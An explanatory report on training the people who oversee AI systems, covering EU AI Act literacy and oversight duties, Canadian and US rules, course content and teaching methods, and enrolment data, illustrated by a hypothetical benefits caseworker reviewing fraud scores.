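# Training the people who oversee AI systems, and whether it changes how institutions behave

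## Who oversees AI systems and what training is meant to do

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to score benefit claims, rank job applicants, read medical scans and search recorded footage for a suspect's face. Many of these systems have overseers, people whose jobs include checking the outputs, approving the purchase, stopping the system when it goes wrong or regulating its use. Many overseers have no background in AI, so governments, courts and employers send them on courses. The training is meant to help overseers understand AI systems and supervise them better, so that institutions with enough trained overseers make fewer and less harmful mistakes. Training has to work through several steps to improve an institution, and each step depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

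### Human oversight and the people who do it

Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people notice, question and override what an AI system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a fuller working definition: a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it, so as to reduce the risks of a specific use. Because oversight is deliberate, being near the system is not enough. Somebody has to assign the task, prepare the person and fit the role into the organisation. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by its effect on the likelihood and severity of harm, so even a well-documented procedure is ineffective if it prevents nothing.

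Practitioners describe a human as "in the loop" when they approve every decision, "on the loop" when they monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and review overall performance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high, while over-the-loop review can handle the volume but catches harm to individuals late.

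Six kinds of overseer come up repeatedly in debates about training, and they differ in what they can see and what they can do about it.

| Overseer | What they must be able to notice | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Professional who checks single outputs | An output that does not fit the case at hand | Override it, seek more information, report a pattern |
| Manager who buys or approves a system | A gap between the supplier's claims and the organisation's own cases; workloads that leave no time for checking | Refuse the purchase, set conditions, suspend use |
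| Regulator or auditor | Missing records, uneven error rates between groups, safeguards that nobody operates | Demand documents and report failings; a regulator can also order changes or impose penalties |
| Judge | Weak AI evidence; an official decision that no human really made | Refuse an authorisation, discount evidence, annul a decision |
| Legislator | Harms that recur across institutions; regulators without staff or powers | Change the law, fund the regulator, open an inquiry |
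| Company director | Risks that managers have not reported; bonuses that reward speed over care | Set limits, demand reports, halt a project |

A doctor or caseworker sees one file at a time, and some faults are not visible in a single file. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, gives the example of biased risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can in effect exclude certain groups from public services. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own. The pattern is visible only across hundreds of refusals, and comparing them is a job for a manager or an auditor.

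Managers also have the power to suspend an AI system, which front-line staff usually lack. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. Article 26, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. Someone senior has to recognise when a suspension is needed, because it stops the system's use in all cases, not just one as an override does.

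Judges can be involved both before and after an AI system is used. Article 26 of the AI Act requires police who want to run a biometric search through recorded material for a particular suspect to seek authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. The Act makes an exception for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. A judge may also have to decide, long after the event, whether an official really reviewed a machine's recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect courts to rely on expert witnesses for this, since a single decision rarely proves that the reviewer deferred to the machine. An expert might, for instance, examine time stamps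 for signs of inattention, and the judge then needs to know enough to weigh that testimony.

One person can hold two of these roles. A radiologist, for example, may use a diagnostic tool and oversee it at the same time. The roles still require different knowledge, which is why the legal blog Data Protection Report, in *AI literacy* (2025), advises employers to work out what each group already knows and still needs to learn before they design a programme.

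### AI literacy and automation bias

Most of the courses are called AI literacy training. Article 3(56) of the AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let providers, deployers and affected persons deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition is broad enough to cover benefit claimants as well as officials. According to *AI literacy*, by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the right content depends on the organisation's role, the system's risk and what staff already know. The July 2026 law softened the employer's duty from ensuring literacy to supporting its development.

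Literacy in this general sense falls short of the ability to oversee a particular system. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do: understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and bring the system to a safe halt. People can learn to interpret an output, but to stop the system they also need an engineer to build a stop button and a manager to let them press it.

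Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they note that psychologists treat this bias mainly as a problem of attention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* why it is hard to overcome. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to something else, and people grow careless after a long run without bad consequences. Tiredness, workload, screen design and the reviewer's accountability for the outcome can also contribute, and a course can directly change few of these.

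People who are repeatedly warned about an AI system may make the opposite error and discount its output even when it is right. Laux and Ruschemeier call this overcorrection and note that a wrong human override can violate someone's rights, just as a wrong score can.

### What a course can act on

Governance capacity is an institution's ability to set rules for AI and carry them out, and it depends on people, procedures, resources and authority. The idea of capacity comes from development aid, where donors had spent decades funding training. *Capacity Development* (2009), a primer from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), places capacity at three levels. Individuals have skills, experience and knowledge. Organisations have structures, policies and procedures. The third level, which UNDP calls the enabling environment, consists of the laws, power relations and social norms that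 set the limits on what both can do.

A course directly affects only individuals. It does not shorten a queue, rewrite a contract or give a regulator new powers. UNDP therefore contrasts stand-alone technology training with training inside a wider programme that includes incentives to apply the new skills and a clear link to the organisation's goals. But the levels do influence one another, so it matters who attends. A manager who learns that reviewers need to see the reasons behind a score can order a change to the screen the next week, while a caseworker can only ask for one.

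### One caseworker, from course to institution

Training is meant to give the people who oversee AI systems knowledge that helps them make better decisions, and those decisions are meant to change how the institution behaves. A legal duty or an internal policy usually prompts the training. Kirkpatrick's four levels of evaluation, the usual scheme for judging training, follow much the same sequence.

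Ana is a caseworker in a city benefits office. Software from an outside supplier gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and claims above 80 go to her. She can clear a claim or suspend the payment. She receives forty claims a day, which leaves twelve minutes for each in an eight-hour day. One claim, from a cleaner, has a score of 91 because four other claimants live at the same address, a house the landlord has divided into bedsits.

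Suppose everything works. The office sends Ana on a course, where she learns that the score measures how closely a claim resembles past fraud cases and does not prove that this one is fraudulent. She notices the shared address, checks it, clears the claim and reports the pattern. Her manager finds the same mistake in sixty other files. The supplier corrects the model, and the office rewrites its instructions to staff.

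The first assumption is that requiring training will produce a course that fits the job. The office may instead buy an hour of slides on the history of neural networks, because that is what the market offers and every department can use it. Ana attends, and the office has done something about AI literacy, even though the course did not cover addresses.

Even a suitable course has to leave the learner with knowledge. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness requirement in Article 14 as a mere duty to notify. Ana might then get only a slide, or a paragraph in the manual, stating that automation bias exists. She could learn to define the term without learning what a wrong score looks like. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases with known errors, which would at least show learners the kinds of errors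 to look for later.

Then she has to use the knowledge at her desk, a step that specialists call transfer of training. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer, and Ana's office can defeat her on any of them:

- *Epistemic access*, or knowing enough about the situation. Her screen shows "91" and no reasons.
- *Causal power*, or the ability to make a difference. If she clears a claim, the software scores it again overnight and returns it to the queue.
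- *Self-control*, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. The cleaner's file is the thirty-seventh of the day.
- *Fitting intentions*, or wanting to reduce the risk. Ana must write a justification each time she rejects a score and none when she accepts it, so she comes to prefer accepting.

Ana might also leave the course suspicious of every score. If ten of her forty daily flags are wrong and she accepts them all, she gets thirty cases right. If she instead rejects half of them without being able to tell which are wrong, she can expect to catch five wrong flags but also reject fifteen sound ones, which leaves twenty cases right. A manager who looked only at her override rate would see it rise from zero to 50 per cent and think the course a success.

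The last assumption is that good individual decisions improve the system as a whole, but they do so only if somebody collects them. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers of single outputs reporting problems to the people who can retrain or redesign the system, but Ana's office may have no such channel. No one counts overrides, the supplier's contract has no clause about corrections, and her manager sees only that she closes fewer files than her colleagues. The cleaner gets the money, but the other sixty claimants do not, and when Ana changes jobs her successor inherits the same queue.

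### Three views of the weak link

People who write about oversight disagree over which of these failures matters most. Some think it is the lack of human capability. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that current regulation assumes people are able to oversee AI and gives them no way to develop that ability. They consider education a cheaper and more durable investment than rules and audits, which need constant revision as technology changes, because good judgment carries over from one system to the next. They want this education at every level from school to professional training, and they want it to teach reflection and restraint as well as facts about AI. Capability clearly matters, since authority won't help Ana if she reads a score of 91 as a 91 per cent chance of fraud. But Xie and Cullen's theory has yet to be tested, and general discernment is not the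 same as knowing why this particular score goes wrong on shared houses.

Others put authority, time and incentives first. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes reviewers who are formally in the loop but lack the time, evidence, authority or incentives to review anything, and treats this as a failure of organisational control. It recommends testing whether reviewers have real power before anyone relies on their presence. Sterz and colleagues add the problem of conflicting roles, as with a recruiter who must both pick the best candidates and correct an unfair ranking. Hardly anyone in this camp calls training useless, and they list expertise among the things a reviewer needs. But they argue that Ana's twelve minutes will limit her whatever she has learned. The first camp would reply that an untrained Ana with an hour per file might spend it looking for reasons to believe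 the score.

The most sceptical view is that training serves mainly to display compliance or shift blame. Critics usually make this charge against human oversight as a whole. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), for example, warns that having a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the person nominally in charge had no real control over. The same criticism can easily be extended to training. Trade advice from the IAPP, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as if it were enough to document oversight, and a folder of course certificates can be used in the same way. If benefits are wrongly suspended, the office can reply that Ana took the course and should have known better. According to Sterz and colleagues, she is morally responsible only if she had the power, knowledge and self-control to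 prevent the harm, and a certificate does not show that she had any of these.

Still, documenting training does not prove bad faith. The Bundesnetzagentur advises employers to do it, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider good records crucial for an expert to reconstruct how an office reviewed its cases. The sceptic has the least reason for suspicion when the employer can also show how long reviewers spend on a file, how often they override the system, and what the office did in response.

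## What the law requires of employers and overseers

In the EU, courses like Ana's stem from Article 4 of the AI Act, which applies to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system, from fraud scores to chatbots, whatever their size or sector. The first version set a target of a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among staff. The version in force since 27 July 2026 drops that target and requires employers only to help their staff learn. Stricter rules for the overseers of high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Canada and the United States regulate this differently. The main difference between all these rules is whether employers must prove that staff attended training, that they are competent, or that their oversight works.

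### How Article 4 changed

Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original article, which applied from 2 February 2025. The article required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy", but it did not define "sufficient". The duty covered employees and anyone else who operated or used the system on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. The measures had to take account of what these people already knew, the setting in which they would use the system, and the people on whom they would use it.

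In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this duty from employers. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to simplify the Act, would instead have the Commission and the member states "encourage" organisations to make their staff AI-literate. The Commission argued that a single duty could not suit every kind of organisation and was therefore ineffective, and that it burdened smaller firms in particular. It also pointed out that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to train their staff. It carried out no impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical. It estimated savings of between €297 million and €433 million, but this covers the whole package and so gives little idea of what complying with Article 4 costs.

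The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* reports that members voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that would still require organisations to take steps to improve their staff's AI literacy. Accounts differ on how strong that duty would be. law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) reports that the committees' text of 18 March kept the wording about a sufficient level of AI literacy, but added that nobody had to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred a voluntary model.

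The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, contains the final text, which is a compromise. Providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before. A new sentence states that the duty "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual. The text keeps the list of things to take into account. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, must recommend common objectives.

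Parliament's resistance mattered mainly because the same package postponed the high-risk rules. Under the Commission's version, the AI Act would not have required any employer to train anyone until those rules began to apply.

### An obligation of means

A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) classifies the new Article 4 as a binding obligation of means, which is a duty to take certain steps rather than to achieve a result. A surgeon, for example, normally has a duty to provide competent care but not to cure the patient.

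Suppose an inspector visits Ana's office and finds that she reads a score of 91 as a 91 per cent chance of fraud. Under the old wording, the inspector could have argued that her literacy was insufficient, though the words "to their best extent" gave the office a defence. Under the new wording, her mistake alone does not establish a breach. The inspector has to examine whether the office took any measures and whether it considered who its caseworkers are, what the score is for and which claimants it affects. The inspector could still object that an hour of slides on the history of neural networks, identical for every department, ignores these factors. It is hard to predict how strong that objection would be, because the article requires employers to take the factors into account without stating how much difference they must make to the course.

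An employer can meet the duty with fairly simple evidence. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests that employers first list which staff use which systems, for what purpose and at what risk. It suggests they then record each measure, including its type, content, length and participants, and check from time to time whether it met its objectives. The regulator does not consider outside certification, a standard course format or an AI officer necessary for compliance. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) similarly advises clients to document their training and awareness programmes, but adds that they need not certify anyone's competence.

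The Commission had interpreted even the stricter wording leniently. Its 2025 questions and answers on AI literacy said that employers had no duty to measure what their staff knew and that an internal record of training was enough. But it also said that giving staff the instructions for use might well be insufficient, and that even a company whose employees only write advertisements with ChatGPT had to warn them about specific risks such as hallucination, in which the system produces plausible but false statements. The amendment therefore changed the text of Article 4 more than it changed the paperwork required of employers.

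The European Commission has collected more than forty examples of AI literacy initiatives, but its *AI talent, skills and literacy* warns that copying another organisation's initiative does not create a presumption of compliance. The practical examples that the Commission must now publish may give employers a clearer benchmark.

### Who can enforce it

The main enforcers of Article 4 are the national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale in a member state comply with EU rules. Their powers over AI literacy began in August 2026, eighteen months after the duty itself. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines. The Commission's questions and answers suggest that a penalty is more likely if there is proof that an incident happened because staff lacked training or guidance.

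According to the same document, the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, was not responsible for enforcement. The July 2026 law changed this for some large companies. With certain exceptions, it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, and of providers whose AI systems form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can fine them for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, which on a plain reading includes Article 4. A city office that only uses one of these companies' chatbots still answers to the national authority.

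A person who blames harm on poor training can also sue under national law, although the AI Act itself creates no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results. If Ana had suspended the cleaner's payment because nobody had taught her what the score meant, the cleaner's lawyer would want to see the training records. The cleaner would normally also have to show that better training would have prevented the mistake, which is difficult when the reviewer had twelve minutes and a screen that gave no reasons.

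### Stricter rules for high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Training is only one item in that list. Ana could have a training certificate but lack competence because she can't recognise a wrong score. Or she could be competent but lack authority because the software puts every claim she clears back in the queue. As Article 26(2) is worded, her office would be in breach in both cases. Under Article 4, the office could answer a complaint about her competence by showing that it had provided a suitable course, and her lack of authority would be irrelevant.

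Article 14(5) adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The penalties are also heavier. The Act lists breaches of Article 26 among the infringements that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Article 4 is not on that list, so outside the AI Office's jurisdiction the fine for neglecting AI literacy depends on national law.

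Even Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent, sets no examination, pass mark or number of training hours, and it leaves the deployer to judge what is "necessary". The deployer also does not have to show that its overseers catch any particular share of wrong outputs. The Commission will probably clarify some of this, because the July 2026 law added Article 26 to the provisions on which it must issue guidelines.

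These rules do not yet apply. The amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Annex III covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so Ana's fraud score would probably qualify as high-risk. If her office installed it in 2025 and the supplier does not change the design, the office has until August 2030 to give her the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires.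 A private employer with an equally old tool for ranking job applicants has no final deadline. According to the Commission's proposal, this exemption should apply to the model of a system rather than to each copy, so a firm could keep buying an unchanged product after the start date.

Until these dates, Article 4 is the only training duty in the AI Act that binds most employers.

### Canada ties training to impact

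Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. Before a department puts a system into operation, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The level determines how much training staff need and whether a human must make the final decision.

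| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Training required | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Documentation on the system's design and functions | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, lasting, hard to reverse | Documentation and completed training courses | A human |
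| IV | Very high, permanent, irreversible | Documentation, recurring courses and a means of verifying completion | A human |

Under the directive, training should teach employees enough about the system to review, explain and oversee its operation. Yet even at level IV, where a decision may be irreversible, departments only have to verify that employees completed the course, which measures attendance rather than ability. The directive still has two advantages over Article 4. Training covers the specific system the employee works with, and staff who handle the most serious decisions have to repeat it. Its weak point is the questionnaire that sets the level, because the department that wants to use the system supplies the answers.

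### American duties to provide, to train and to attend

The US AI Training Act of 2022 covers a narrower group, mainly the federal acquisition workforce, the officials who plan, buy and manage what agencies use. It requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to provide a training programme on how AI works, what it can do for government and what risks it carries, including discrimination and threats to privacy. OMB must update the programme at least every two years.

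The statute places the duty to act on OMB and does not itself order any official to enrol. It requires OMB to measure participation and collect feedback from participants. Feedback belongs to the first level of Kirkpatrick's scale, reaction. A programme could meet the statute's requirements with high enrolment and contented participants even if nobody became better at spotting a weak bid.

Presidential policy goes further for consequential uses. In April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and a companion, M-25-22, on how they buy it. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. One of these practices is to ensure that the people who operate such a system have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage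 its risks. This competence standard resembles Article 26. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put the minimum practices in place and required them to stop using systems that fell short, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. A later administration can undo the memorandum more easily than a statute, and M-25-21 replaced one that was barely a year old.

The simplest rule is Washington DC's, which requires city government staff to take a course on AI. A mandate like this tracks whether staff complete the course. It solves a problem that the AI Training Act leaves open, where a programme can exist for years but the people who need it never sign up. But a course for a whole workforce has to suit both people who will never oversee an AI system and people who do so all day, which limits how much it can teach about any one system.

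None of these rules requires an employer to prove that training worked. Article 26 and M-25-21 require competence, while Canada's directive and the Washington DC mandate measure compliance by course completion. The AI Training Act requires a count of participants, and Article 4 requires suitable measures, which need not include a course.

### Should the law count inputs?

Training duties based on what an employer provides have much in their favour. An employer controls the course it offers, the time it allows and the people it sends, but has much less control over what each of them remembers six months later. A law that punished an employer for one forgetful employee would be unfair and hard to apply.

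Cost matters too, especially for small firms. For a five-person agency that drafts advertisements with a chatbot, a half-hour briefing on how chatbots invent facts, with a dated attendance record, would plausibly satisfy Article 4. If the law made the agency examine its staff, someone would first have to write a valid test, and the expense could easily exceed the harm from a bad advertisement. Unlike a fixed syllabus, a flexible duty also lets the employer change the training when the tools change, without waiting for a new law. The regulator can check a file of records in an afternoon.

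Critics of input duties can cite the same records as their main evidence. Ana's office could complete its records without changing her workload, screen or incentives. Worse, such a duty steers money towards whatever an inspector can see. If a generic course and a course built around the fraud score lead to similar certificates, a manager with a tight budget has a reason to choose the generic one.

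In 2025 the Commission accepted part of this criticism, calling the old Article 4 ineffective, and concluded that the law should demand less of employers. A critic who agrees that the article was ineffective could as easily conclude that the law should demand more, at least of organisations whose systems can cut off someone's income.

Counting results instead would also create problems. Serious errors may be rare, and an office that finds few of them may have excellent reviewers, poor reviewers or a very good system. Overrides are easy to count, but reviewers can easily inflate the number. As Ana's example showed, a reviewer who rejects half of all scores at random looks vigilant but makes the outcomes worse.

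A competence standard avoids much of this if someone tests competence. Ana's office could give her forty old claims to which it already knows the answers, including ten that were wrongly flagged, and count how many of the ten she catches and how many correct flags she rejects. The test would take a day of her time, plus the work of choosing the files. That is too much to require of the advertising agency, but it is a small burden for an office that can suspend people's benefits. The most sensible arrangement is therefore a light input duty for everyone and a tested standard for people who oversee serious decisions. The EU and Canada already demand more as the risk rises, but neither Article 26 nor Canada's directive requires a test like Ana's. A deployer can still offer a certificate as evidence of competence and wait to see whether the regulator accepts it.

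## What the courses teach, who takes them and who pays

The law rarely specifies what an AI course must contain, so employers and course providers decide. InnovateUS, one of the largest providers in the United States, is a non-profit initiative that offers free courses to public employees. Its introductory course, like many courses designed for a whole workforce, is mainly about using chatbots and similar tools at work. Few of its topics concern how to test or stop a system that affects decisions about other people.

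### Awareness, tool use and oversight

Officials can learn three things on an AI course. Awareness means knowing what AI is, where the organisation uses it and what can go wrong. Skill in using tools includes writing a good prompt and keeping confidential data out of a public chatbot. Skill in oversight means being able to test a system on cases with known answers, recognise its typical errors, stop it when necessary and understand an audit of it.

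Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, an article on InnovateUS's training, describes a case from the Australian state of Victoria that involved more than one of these. A child protection worker with no training in AI used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker entered private information about the family and did not notice that the chatbot's text played down signs of danger. A short awareness course could have prevented the first mistake, because the worker only needed to know a rule. To avoid the second, the worker had to compare the draft with the file and suspect that a fluent summary might leave out what mattered most. A course on faster drafting would not have helped with that, and might have led the worker to use the chatbot more often.

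Understanding an audit also takes specific knowledge. Suppose an auditor reports that a fraud detector is 95 per cent accurate for both honest and fraudulent claims, and that 100 of every 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The system catches 95 of the fraudulent claims but also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. About five in six flags are therefore wrong, even though the 95 per cent figure is correct. A manager who has learned only that AI "can make mistakes" would probably miss this and approve buying the system.

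### What the syllabuses contain

InnovateUS's *Using Generative AI at Work* lists five topics: the fundamentals of generative AI, examples of its use in government, the main tools, security and ethics, and the wider risks and opportunities for society. The examples and tools are training in tool use, and most of the rest is awareness training. The list does not include testing a system, stopping it or reading an audit. InnovateUS's *At-your-own pace online courses* describes a two-part programme whose second part covers risks and resilience, but these are largely the risks of an employee's own use of AI.

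InnovateUS also has a course of 21 videos for managers. Silverman's *InnovateUS launches Responsible AI for Public Professionals* lists topics including the difference between machine learning and generative AI, how to choose worthwhile projects, how to implement them responsibly and how to develop staff. Oversight would fit most naturally under responsible implementation. A workshop that InnovateUS ran with Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, listed in *Past Workshops*, comes closer to what Ana needs. It teaches when prediction and automation work, when they don't and how to tell the difference.

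University courses have more time. NYU Wagner's *Generative AI Public Sector Use Responsibility and Regulation* starts with practice in writing prompts and examples from government, then covers seven principles for responsible use, the first of which is risk assessment and management. Open Forum for AI's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum* offers free syllabuses for others to adapt. The skills it lists for a generative AI course include policy analysis, policy writing and "regulatory fluency". These would be more useful for drafting a rule than for checking whether a system complies with it.

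The shares in the table below are estimates based on the listed topics. They are rough because a topic may take two minutes or an hour.

| Course | Intended for | Main content | Share about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Generative AI at Work | Any public employee | Tools, uses, security, effects on society | Under a tenth |
| Scaling AI in Your Organization | Managers | Choosing projects, implementation, staff development | About a quarter |
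| Prediction, Automation, and Decision Making with AI | Public employees | When prediction and automation fail | Most of it |
| NYU Wagner's course | Students entering government | Prompts, uses in government, principles of responsible use | A third to a half |

Even introductory courses teach people to check what a chatbot writes for them. Georgia, which uses InnovateUS's courses, requires staff to label AI-generated content and check it for accuracy, hallucinations and bias, according to the Georgia Technology Authority (2025). This is a form of oversight, but it is easier than Ana's, because an employee who asks for a draft usually knows the subject and can throw the draft away. Ana did not ask for the score, cannot see how the software calculated it and has to decide whether a stranger gets paid.

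Learners' preferences explain part of the emphasis on tools. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, runs the Government AI Campus, a collection of free courses, events and self-assessments. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) lists sign-ups for six event topics. Using AI tools in government work attracted 2,757 people, speeding up work 2,408 and writing prompts 2,011. These three practical topics account for 79 per cent of all the sign-ups listed. Lessons from AI regulation around the world attracted 845. People who volunteer for a course understandably want skills that will soon help them in their own work, and the benefits of oversight go mostly to other people.

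### Five ways to teach it

Short online modules are the cheapest method. Learners watch a few videos, take a quiz and download a certificate. Each additional learner costs the provider almost nothing, and a corrected video reaches everyone at once. Modules work well for teaching facts and rules, such as which data employees must never paste into a chatbot. But the examples come from other workplaces, and it is easier to write a quiz that tests memory than one that tests judgment.

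In a workshop on participants' own cases, Ana and her colleagues bring old files with the names removed. The trainer asks everyone to judge a claim before seeing its score, then reveals the score and has them explain any disagreement. If three caseworkers have each brought a claim from a shared house, the group may discover the address problem by itself. The workshop takes a day of everyone's time and a trainer who knows the software. It also requires reliable information about how the old cases turned out, because otherwise the group may agree on a wrong answer and become more certain of it.

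Trainers can also plant errors by mixing wrong outputs with correct ones. The learner accepts or rejects each output, and the trainer then reveals the answer and explains which signs pointed to the error. Airport security uses a version of this on the job. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows screeners afterwards whether they missed one. If half the practice outputs are wrong, learners may come to expect frequent errors and reject correct outputs at work. But if only one in two hundred is wrong, as may be the case at work, they need hours of practice to see a handful of errors. A trainer can start with many errors and make them rarer as the learner improves.

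A tabletop exercise trains the group instead. Staff sit round a table in their real roles while a facilitator describes an invented emergency. For example, the supplier has updated the fraud model overnight and the number of flagged claims has doubled. Ana describes what she would see on her screen. Her manager has to decide whether to suspend the system, how to process claims in the meantime and who will inform the supplier and the authorities. They may find that nobody has the supplier's weekend telephone number, which the office can fix the next day. The exercise does little for Ana's ability to recognise a wrong score, so she still needs practice on cases.

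Fellowships and placements are the slowest and most expensive method. Fellows spend months in a government office working on real purchases, bills or investigations. They learn from colleagues which objections are taken seriously and who can act on them, something no module can teach. But such a programme may train only dozens of people a year, and if they leave when the placement ends, the office loses most of what they learned.

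### Judges, legislators and policy specialists

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, launched a free online course on AI and the rule of law in 2022 for judges, prosecutors and court staff. Three of its six modules cover why digital change matters to courts, how courts adopt AI and how online courts work. The others cover algorithmic bias in judicial decisions, human rights, and ethics and governance. The bias module is the most relevant to oversight because it should help a judge question, for example, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. But a judge needs their country's rules of evidence to exclude the score or give it less weight, and a global course cannot cover any one country's rules in depth. UNESCO has mainly publicised how many people and countries the course has reached, which does not show whether judges now treat AI evidence differently.

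Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs a boot camp lasting a few days, where academics teach congressional staff from both parties. Training aides rather than elected members is sensible because aides draft the bills and the questions for hearings, but they also change jobs often. The public evidence on the boot camp is largely praise from participants, which falls under reaction, the first of Kirkpatrick's levels.

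The Horizon Fellowship serves policy specialists. It teaches people with expertise in AI and other new technologies how government works, then places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington for up to two years. Some alumni have stayed in public policy. That is a more demanding measure of success than participant satisfaction, but people who win a competitive fellowship might well have built such careers without it.

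### How many people have taken a course

Providers' enrolment figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Programme | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| InnovateUS | Over 250,000 | People trained in AI, human-centred design or data analysis |
| Government AI Campus | 100,000 by July 2025 | Public servants reached, including visitors to the site |
| US State Department | About 55,000 in two years | People trained in generative AI |
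| United Arab Emirates | Over 54,000 | Public servants for whom AI training is mandatory |
| India's iGOT Karmayogi | Over 10 million in 2025 | Registered users of a platform with courses on all subjects |
| UK civil service | 400,000 | Staff whom the government planned to train in 2025 |

India's figure is the largest but the least informative about AI training, because iGOT Karmayogi is the government's general online learning platform for officials. A user who has taken only a course on office procedure counts as much as one who has studied algorithmic bias. The British figure is a target. In January 2026 the UK government announced a new National School of Government and Public Services to bring more civil service training back in-house, with AI among its subjects. The State Department's figure, from Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, concerns a specific tool,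 the department's internal chatbot, StateChat. The department trained people while it expanded the chatbot so they could use what they had learned.

Requiring workers to take the courses greatly increases attendance. Reboot Democracy reports that InnovateUS has trained 32,981 workers in Washington DC, about 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio. The District has less than a tenth of Ohio's population, but it was the first major American city to require the training, according to InnovateUS's *Upskilling the Public Sector*.

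Far more people in government still use AI than have been trained in it. Apolitical polled 304 members of its community in July 2025 and found that 82 per cent used generative AI at work, 51 per cent had received guidance on it and 25 per cent had received training. People who join an AI learning platform probably use AI more than their colleagues do, so the 82 per cent is probably too high for government as a whole.

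### The InnovateUS study of October 2026

The largest set of survey data on these courses comes from InnovateUS's own research arm, the Observatory of Public Sector AI, which published its first report in October 2026. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives the main numbers. The researchers analysed 106,300 pre-course and 67,002 post-course responses, collected between June 2024 and May 2026. The pre-course survey covered whether people had used generative AI, whether they had used it at work and, if not, why. The post-course survey covered how they rated their own knowledge and confidence and how they intended to use AI.

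Before their first course, 51 per cent of participants had never used generative AI and another 14 per cent had tried it only in private life. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use*, refers to these two groups together as the "nearly two-thirds" without workplace experience. Among the non-users, 28 per cent thought that AI did not apply to their role, 23 per cent did not know how to use it and 19 per cent were unsure whether they were allowed to. A course can help those who did not know how to use AI, but a clear email from the head of the office might do more for those who were unsure whether they were allowed to.

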